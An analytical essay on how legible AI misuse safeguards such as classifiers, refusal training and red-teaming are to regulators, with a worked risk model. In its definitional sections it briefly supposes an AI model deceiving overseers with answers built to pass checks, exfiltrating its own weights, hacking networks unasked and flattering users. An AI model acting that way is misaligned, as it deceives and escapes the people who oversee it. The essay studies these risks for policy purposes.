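# How legible misuse safeguards are to regulators, and what trust they earn AI developers

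## The argument and the terms it uses

Misuse safeguards are measures that keep people from using an AI model's dangerous abilities to do harm. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is one example. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The obvious reason to build misuse safeguards is to prevent attacks, but there is also a political reason. Governments have policed weapons and hacking for decades, so a developer can describe its safeguards against them in terms officials already know, and can invite officials to test those safeguards. The credibility this earns might help the developer later, when the concern is AI systems escaping human control, a danger governments have far less experience with. But some people fear that officials who learn to think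 of AI safety as a matter of weapons and hacking will stop considering other risks.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies AI risks largely by which party intends harm. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the model knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, as when it gives its overseers a confident answer that it knows is wrong but that is good enough to survive their checks. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, to include a bias that training has left in the model and harm that the model does not try to hide. For most purposes, it is enough to define a misaligned model as one that pursues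 aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, if an agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server and keeps running there, its operators have lost control of that copy. Shah and colleagues treat unintended loss of control as one kind of misalignment, but much misalignment falls far short of it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman gives the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users. Bowman considers sycophancy clear misalignment but says it calls for quite different tests and remedies from those for a model that sabotages its overseers.

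If a person tells a model to break into a company's network, that is misuse. If the model breaks in unasked, as a quick way to finish a harmless task, that is misalignment, and it becomes loss of control if nobody can stop it. The company may see the same intrusion in either case.

In October 2026, three US agencies tried to define this boundary: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They defined a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies distinguished this from the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target rather than the source,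 though a single event can be both. If an outsider hides commands in material that the agent processes, known as prompt injection, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so they count as misuse. Some cases are still mixed, such as one Shah and colleagues imagine in which a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights.

### The safeguards and the bodies that judge them

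Developers combine several safeguards because each has known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry association's catalogue for biology, starts with filtering the training data to remove material such as protocols for engineering pathogens. Filtering can also remove useful biology, and the model may still piece together the missing knowledge from harmless material. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, though a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, can get past it. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones they score as dangerous. An attacker can try to evade them by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, and they sometimes block legitimate scientists. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time,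 and may reserve some abilities for users whose identity they have checked. Every member firm's safety framework mentions refusal training and automated monitoring, but only some mention data filtering and custom-built classifiers. These safeguards protect only the developer's own service. Someone who steals the model's weights can strip the protections out, so Shah and colleagues count the security of the weights as a misuse safeguard too.

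A few public bodies judge these measures, and the legal basis for their work differs widely. In the United States the civilian one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department, which created it in June 2025 from the former US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists among its duties signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about it predate the change and use the older name. It is a small office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing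 its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House.

The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, handles most of the classified side. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days to set up a scheme for testing the most advanced models, with NIST consulting. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the NSA formally determines which models meet the scheme's threshold. The threshold concerns hacking ability. Developers may give officials access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* adds that the White House has exempted models whose weights anyone can download. The administration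 finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither side has to publish results or disclose that a review took place. The Commerce Department can also use its power over exports, as it did in June 2026 to force Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model offline.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies the safety of AI models and has usually tested new ones before release, but it relies on developers to submit them voluntarily. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic declined to submit one model in September 2026, and later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test their newest models first. The European Union's AI Office, part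 of the European Commission, has legal authority to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Some American states also have their own laws. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can sue those that do not comply. After the November 2026 elections, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought the states might move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

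### What "legible" means

The term "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he writes that the premodern state knew little about its subjects' wealth, their land, or even who they were. Officials therefore recast complex local customs in a standard form that the central government could record and monitor. Permanent surnames, uniform weights and land registers made a society legible, which for Scott means arranged so that a state can tax it, conscript from it and prevent rebellion.

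Scott gives the everyday example of a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road, because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names work well for the people who use them. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears only that name cannot tell where to send help. On state maps, the road is Route 77. In his Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott writes that names like Route 77 exist to guide an official "stranger", someone who has to find the right place without knowing the area.

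Regulators are strangers of this kind inside an AI company. A misuse safeguard is legible to an official when its description uses terms the official already works with and the official's agency can check it by methods the agency accepts. Familiar terms are not enough, because an agency that can't check a safeguard has to take the developer's word for it. Scott makes a similar point about outsiders who can't get around without a local guide and so are at the guide's mercy. By this definition, a safeguard can be legible to one agency and not to another. The NSA, for example, may be able to check a claim about a model's hacking ability that a state attorney general has no means of testing.

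In Scott's cases, states imposed the grid, often against resistance, whereas AI developers volunteer to be seen. One reason to volunteer is that being visible can also benefit the governed. In a reply to Scott, the economist Brad DeLong argued that states cannot protect people and places they cannot see.

It is easy to slide from "legible" to "important", and the Connecticut road is a good guard against it. Where a road leads is perhaps the most important fact about it, and the local names carry that fact while the number drops it. The software engineer and writer Wei Dai draws the same distinction for AI. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable, and illegible if it is obscure to them or sits in a common blind spot. Nothing in that distinction ranks the problems by how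 much damage they could do. (Dai's test is looser than the one above, since a policymaker can understand a problem without having any accepted way to check a solution.)

Measuring a thing does not make it legible either. Early modern villages measured grain and cloth all the time, but the bushel and the ell varied from place to place, so a distant treasury could learn very little from the figures. AI developers' figures from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard to find its weak points, have a similar weakness. They can show how hard it is to extract a dangerous ability from a model, but Shah and colleagues concede that more research is needed to connect that difficulty to the overall risk, which an official would want to know.

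A legible claim can also be false, or become false once people rely on it. France once taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, on the sensible assumption that bigger houses had more of them. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The openings were still easy to count, but the count had become a less accurate measure of a house's size. Scott reports that the effects on rural health lasted more than a century.

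### The argument in steps

With these terms the political case for misuse safeguards comes down to three premises and a fork.

1. Misuse safeguards fit categories that law and security agencies already have.
2. So a developer can show that the safeguards work.
3. Showing it earns the developer trust.
4. Then either (a) the trust carries over to loss of control, or (b) it narrows what officials count as AI safety.

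The opening premise has support from both industry and government. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, described an "if-then commitment", by which a developer promises certain protections if a model reaches a certain ability. Its worked example was a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The primer also noted that Anthropic had loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In 2025, the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

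The Carnegie primer pointed to red-teaming as a way for a developer to show that its safeguards work. A dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, attacks the safeguards and certifies them only if it fails to break them. Shah and colleagues include such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but the safeguards have held up well enough under attack.

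The idea that proof leads to trust seems to be more a working assumption than a claim anyone defends at length. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to making the claim in September 2026, after the company submitted a new model for US government review. CBS News quotes him calling the process "productive" and predicting that close work with safety institutes in several countries would grow more important. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues from the public's side that Americans should not have to accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions alone, without verifiable evidence.

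The clearest statement of carry-over is in a 2025 online forum exchange. Dave Orr, who had just become head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, posted a recruiting notice, *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (Orr, 2025). One reader objected that misalignment was the greater danger and that working on it was a better use of people's time. Another replied that "the main case for working on safeguards is transfer to misalignment risk", both through the methods and through the "policy/politics" that the work "maybe" helps with.

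Those are separate claims. Methods for preventing misuse can carry over to misalignment without any official trusting anyone. A system that monitors users for signs of bomb-making can in principle monitor the model as well, and Shah and colleagues list monitoring and access control among the defences against both risks. Company commitments can also extend from misuse to misalignment. In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with misuse, but would require a documented case addressing misalignment risks once models passed a further threshold. The numbered argument depends on the political claim, which requires some official to trust a developer on misalignment because of its work on misuse.

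Wei Dai's post comes closest to founding the narrowing branch, although its argument is about timing. Dai reasons that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while problems they can understand remain unsolved. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems leaders cannot see. One commenter applied the worry to institutions and to society's "filters for what counts as a 'real problem.'" Another wrote that they cared slightly less about CBRN work after reading the post.

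Of the two branches, only carry-over requires every earlier step, because a developer has to win trust before that trust can extend to anything else. Narrowing could happen without any trust, since officials might focus on weapons and hacking simply because they know how to check for those dangers. Both could also happen at once, in different agencies or in the same one. Or trust might stay limited to misuse and not change how governments treat loss of control.

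## Which legal and security categories the safeguards fit

Some American rules on weapons and hacking control objects, some control acts, and a few control information or the people who may receive it. Most misuse safeguards work on the text that passes between a user and a model, so how well they fit a rule depends on how close that text is to what the rule controls.

| Body of rules | What it governs | Nearest safeguard |
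|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons bans | Making or holding a weapon | Refusal training, weapons classifiers |
| Pathogen rules | Possession of listed organisms and toxins | Vetted access for biologists |
| Nuclear secrecy | Information, whoever holds it | Nuclear classifier |
| Export control | Transfer of items or know-how to foreign places and people | Security of the weights, output filters |
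| Computer-crime law | Entering or damaging a computer without permission | Cyber classifiers, account monitoring |
| Vulnerability disclosure | A flaw in a particular product | Jailbreak reports and bounties |
| Bank-style customer checks | A client's identity and conduct | Identity checks, account monitoring |

### Weapons and pathogens

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 require states to give up these weapons, and both define a weapon largely by its purpose. A laboratory may hold a toxin in a type and quantity that suits medicine or defence, but the same toxin is a weapon if no peaceful purpose justifies the stock. US statutes apply the bans to individuals, making it a crime to knowingly produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly make or acquire a chemical weapon. The chemical-weapons statute also covers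 anyone who knowingly assists.

Refusal training and weapons classifiers are the matching safeguards, and developers hire weapons specialists to strengthen them. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme*, a Romanian article based on a BBC report, Anthropic advertised for someone with at least five years' experience defending against chemical weapons or explosives and some knowledge of radiological "dirty bombs". OpenAI advertised for a researcher in biological and chemical risks.

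Misuse safeguards are hard to fit to legal categories that depend on purpose. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company had stopped, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. A prosecutor would have to prove that somebody meant to have a weapon, but a classifier can only assess the wording of a conversation, and a vaccine researcher might use the same words.

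The rules on dangerous pathogens avoid this difficulty because they govern possession. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it may hold a listed organism or toxin, such as Ebola virus, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. A developer that reserves its biology features for vetted scientists does something similar. But the federal list covers physical materials, and anyone may read about Ebola virus without registering. The developer has to draw up its own list of dangerous knowledge and decide who counts as a legitimate biologist.

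### Nuclear secrecy and the NNSA classifier

Nuclear law comes closer, because it governs information directly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a class of secrets called Restricted Data. According to DOE's *Restricted Data*, this class covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of the special nuclear material they need, unless the government has declassified it. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Restricted Data*, explains that many read "all" to mean that such information is "born classified", even if no government agency created it. On that reading, a nuclear weapon design that a chatbot worked out from public physics would be secret as soon as the chatbot produced it.

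The government tried to enforce something like this in 1979, when it won a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had worked from unclassified sources. It dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar material. The criminal provision is narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses such data can go to prison for life if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A lesser offence requires reason to believe the data will have that effect.

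The secrecy also makes it hard for a company to build a nuclear safeguard alone, because its staff can't test whether a model gives away weapons secrets they aren't allowed to know. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. From April 2024, NNSA specialists red-teamed the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they did this in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

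After a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic began work on a classifier to tell worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time, much as a spam filter labels email.

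Secrecy also complicated testing, because the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

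In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the errors were missed detections, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning. The test had a little over 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags as many as 3 or 4% of harmless conversations could, with some luck, make no mistakes on 80 of them.

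Almost every conversation in real use is harmless, so even a classifier with a tiny false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless conversations than concerning ones. Suppose ten conversations in a million are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. For every million conversations, it would catch nine or ten of the concerning ones and flag about a thousand harmless ones.

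Anthropic had false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not give a false-alarm rate for live traffic.

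Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the project as "security theater". According to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, the argument is that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal any. That is a fair challenge, and Anthropic's account does not answer it because it omits what the year of red-teaming found. But the *Progressive* affair is a reason to doubt that a model needs access to secrets to produce something sensitive. A capable model might also piece together a design from open sources.

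Anthropic promised to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and later listed the classifier among past projects when it announced a broader partnership with the Energy Department. Early in 2026, in a dispute unrelated to nuclear safeguards, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier by itself, but it would have trouble updating the list of warning signs without the agency that wrote it.

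### Export control

The Commerce Department used export control against Anthropic in June 2026, but this legal category fits a chatbot awkwardly. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these cover nearly every item in the United States and every American item abroad, though most need no licence. Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

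"Items" include software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. The regulations don't cover published information, the results of fundamental research, or the content of ordinary university courses. So a model that repeats a published paper on a toxin gives a foreign user nothing the regulations control, yet a biology classifier may well block the answer. The form of the information can also matter, since a printed book of encryption source code is exempt but the same code in electronic form generally is not.

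An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", but sharing technology or source code with a foreign national inside the country can also count. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer who works there on a visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". This applies only if the company actually reveals the technology or source code, which the regulations call a "release". Sharing object code, the machine-readable version of a program, does not count as a deemed export.

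BIS usually imposes new controls through published rules, but it can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain transactions, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces this power to concerns about weapons of mass destruction and says that Commerce has used it fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national anywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice of legal basis odd because Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

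Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things a developer might be exporting when a foreigner uses its model. The model's weights fit export control most clearly, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would mostly affect the company's foreign employees. The model's answers might qualify if they contain information needed for controlled products, such as tools for cyberattack. The third and broadest possibility is access to the model itself. Export control has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, but in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to such use.

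Commerce could reply that access does transfer the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions (distillation). Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations don't treat handing over object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

Misuse safeguards best fit the theory about answers. If a company's filters reliably block answers that contain controlled information, nothing controlled reaches the foreign user, so Rozenshtein thinks the case for a total ban depends on whether the filters work. Otherwise, export law restricts access mainly by a recipient's nationality and location, while a classifier restricts it by what the recipient asks. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it had to shut off everyone. An American in Ohio, meanwhile, may lawfully receive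 plenty of controlled technology that a classifier would refuse to provide.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, attributes the problem to rules written for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, which Commerce was applying to a service that anyone can call at any time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly argues that the model's weights stay in the country while people abroad can use its capability. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden administration's controls on model weights, but the official text still contained provisions on them in August 2026. Reddie says BIS does not enforce the licence requirement.

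Export control has a poor record with digital goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Developers also lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

### Computer crime, software flaws and customer checks

The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission or damage one. To prevent these crimes, developers use classifiers to block requests for attack tools and monitor their users for hackers. These safeguards have trouble detecting whether a user has permission. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos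 model found weaknesses in highly secure government computers within hours. The test was lawful because US intelligence agencies had arranged it with the company. Nearly the same prompts from someone without permission could have been the start of a crime.

Security specialists also have a routine for handling software flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The flaw gets a catalogue number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much damage an attack would do. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting and gives federal agencies deadlines for fixing them.

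AI developers invite reports of jailbreaks and sometimes pay for them, a practice borrowed from software security. The severity scoring used for software flaws is harder to apply, because it mainly measures damage to the flawed system and the systems connected to it. A jailbreak doesn't damage the developer's servers. The harm occurs later and elsewhere, and depends on what information the model can provide.

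A jailbreak's severity may also depend on what else is available to attackers, which a conventional severity score doesn't take into account. AP reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Hoefer points out that a government could restrict a model because it has a dangerous ability, or only if it adds to what an adversary can already get. The same jailbreak would have a different severity under each approach, and officials had not published a standard for choosing between them.

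Bank-style vetting fits differently because it governs an ongoing relationship. American banks must verify their customers' identities, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. A developer that checks identities before opening up its strongest hacking features, and then monitors the accounts, does much the same. In June 2026 OpenAI went further and let the US government vet GPT-5.6 customers one by one, according to TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"*.

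But a bank has a legal duty to do these things, an office to send its reports to, and protection from lawsuits over what it reports. Most AI developers choose their own standards and decide whom to tell. Reddie worries that this makes companies the gatekeepers of strategically important technology, even though their commercial interests don't always match the public's.

### The lack of a duty

Most of these laws punish people who make weapons or break into computers, and few require a supplier of general information to refuse a question. A safeguard can therefore look like compliance with a law that does not apply to it.

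The exceptions depend heavily on what the supplier knows. A 1999 US statute forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student does. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone will probably use it for hacking. US export regulations bar Americans from supporting the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but this ban also depends largely on knowledge unless BIS has sent a notice. A company with millions of users will rarely know what any of them intends. Monitoring could change that, and a developer that flags a user as a likely bomb-maker but keeps serving them is in a worse legal position than one that doesn't monitor its users. Newer AI statutes that name CBRN and cyber risks, such as California's, come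 closer to imposing a direct duty, though they mostly require developers to plan and report.

This matters for the political argument because a duty gives an official something definite to certify, as when a bank examiner finds that a bank has met its obligations. The NNSA could tell Anthropic that the classifier's labels were correct, but it had no rule under which to declare the classifier sufficient, and Anthropic would not have broken any nuclear law by leaving it out. A good safeguard also doesn't protect a company from a licence requirement imposed by letter.

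Defenders of the argument can reply that familiarity is useful even without a duty, and I think they are largely right about the officials. NNSA staff could write a list of warning signs because the agency already employed people who could recognize a dangerous nuclear question without a statute to define one. In a speech in June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the abilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons", and an audience of security officials would have needed little explanation of why they might want to control them.

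It is less clear whether familiarity helps the developer. Commerce could move against Anthropic overnight because it already had a letter for dangerous exports, even though the letter fitted poorly. Ratcliffe's comparison may also have made strict control seem natural, and it doesn't set a standard for how good a safeguard has to be. Hoefer notes that it is much easier for an agency to restrict any model with a sensitive ability than to work out what the model adds to the abilities already available. An agency that checks only whether a model has a sensitive ability will have little use for a developer's evidence that its safeguards work.

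### A model that acts against its developer's wishes

Suppose a model breaks into a company's network, or copies its own weights to a server abroad, when neither its developer nor its user wanted it to. Most of the categories above would be hard to apply. Computer-crime law requires a person who meant to enter the network, the weapons bans require someone with a purpose, and the crime of disclosing nuclear secrets requires a guilty state of mind. A court can't convict software, and the developer intended none of it. Vetting customers wouldn't help either, since the customer may have done nothing wrong.

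Export control law could more easily cover a model that copies its own weights to a foreign server, because its definition of an export depends on an item leaving the country, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. If the weights needed a licence, their arrival on that server might count as an unlicensed export by the developer. A court would still have to decide whether a company "sends" something that its own model has taken. Nuclear secrecy law might also cover part of the problem, because information can be Restricted Data regardless of who or what produced it.

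Vulnerability disclosure doesn't require a culprit. A researcher could report that a certain version of a model breaks out of its test environment, as they would report any other defect. But disclosure works best for flaws that others can reproduce and the developer can patch, and a model may misbehave only once in thousands of runs, for reasons nobody understands.

The pathogen rules are perhaps the most promising, because they were written for things that can spread without anyone intending it. A registered laboratory must contain its organisms and report any theft, loss or release, no matter who was to blame. Under similar rules, an AI developer would have to register its most capable models, keep them contained and report any escape. Officials would first have to list the models that need containment and define "escape" for a model that can do harm over the internet without leaving the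 building.

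## What a developer can prove about a misuse safeguard

No weapons or computer-crime law specifies how strong a classifier has to be, so a developer that wants to prove its safeguards work must first decide what "work" means. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025, suggests a five-step way to do this. Anthropic's published case for its safeguards addressed much the same points three months later, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out.

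### The five steps

The developer begins by stating which harm it wants to prevent, who might cause it, and what it assumes about them. For example, a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out.

Anthropic's policy required a model at this level to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its CBRN abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a duty to identify the likeliest ways a model could help someone build and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in their way. Its main analysis focuses on people with a basic scientific or technical education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It leaves out threats that need only a short conversation, though Anthropic admitted that it could not be confident about how likely they were. Anthropic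 also acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly. All the later steps depend on these choices by the developer.

Next the developer describes its safeguards. UK AISI wants the description to cover measures that stop users getting harmful answers, measures that keep dangerous people off the system, and measures that keep the others effective over time. Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked conversations as they happened, at first only for biological weapons. Slower, more accurate monitoring ran afterwards. The company exempted some vetted customers from the classifiers. It also offered up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject, and hired contractors to watch for jailbreaks on black markets.

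The third step is to gather evidence. UK AISI accepts red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks, and it recommends that outsiders collect or check the evidence. Before the release, Anthropic combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 test prompts, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked everything from an internal trial on planning an attack. They blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions, but Anthropic did not expect them to block every question because those sets leave out the most hazardous material. An official needs to know what the questions were to interpret a block rate.

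Safeguards can weaken as attackers learn, so the fourth step is a plan for retesting them. Anthropic promised a review at least once a year, and corrective action within 30 days of learning about a change that undermined its argument. To test how well it could repair a classifier, it took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, trained a new classifier on variations of the older half, and tried it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but in one set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless ones that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

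Finally, the developer decides whether all this is enough, writes down why, and ideally shows the reasoning to outside critics. Anthropic decided that it was enough, partly because it forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over six months, that could mean 18 to 36 days, which might be enough for a patient attacker who used every one of them. Anthropic answered that most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, and that it would consider more burdensome defences if jailbreaks appeared more often than it expected.

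UK AISI's steps don't include a pass mark. Two developers could follow them equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same safeguards.

### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

Anthropic declined to put a number on the remaining risk, saying there are no solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks to base one on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published the same month by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at UK AISI, shows how a hypothetical developer might quantify this risk. The developer sets a limit on the harm it is willing to add to the world, measured in deaths or money per year, and then argues that its model with safeguards stays below it.

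The paper concentrates on novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write requests that a novice would need to make, and a red team tries to get the system to answer them. The developer records how long each tester takes to get past the safeguards. It lets testers keep using the system when a real attacker would be banned, since banning them would leave it with very little data. A separate team estimates how much time a real attacker would lose to a ban, and the developer adds this to each tester's total.

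The developer then feeds these times into what the paper calls an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after spending that time. The expected damage per year is

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without its model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the model adds.

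The red-team results come in through *p(t)*. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would make *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E(r)* days, then

*p*guarded*(r/Q + E(r)) = p*unguarded*(r/Q)*

In this model, safeguards delay attackers but don't lower their eventual chance of success. The safeguards reduce risk only because some attackers run out of time or patience first.

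Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that there are 100 attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. For every month of useful work with the model, an attacker must spend two more months getting past the safeguards. The attacker therefore gets as much done in three months with the guarded model as in one month with the unguarded one.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
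|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.08 | 1.22 | 0.16 |

Without the model, the expected damage is $80 million a year. The unguarded model raises it to $1.22 billion and the guarded one to $160 million, so the guarded model adds $80 million. If the developer's limit on added damage is $100 million a year, it can release the guarded model.

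Now suppose real attackers are better than the red team and lose only half their time to the safeguards. Three months with the guarded model are then worth a month and a half with the unguarded one (say a 0.5% chance of success), and six months are worth three (2%). Expected successes rise to 0.35 a year, the model adds $270 million in expected harm, and it fails the test. It would also fail if the safeguards were as good as first thought but there were 200 attempts a year instead of 100. Red-teaming can't reveal an error in the number of attempts, which comes from a survey of experts.

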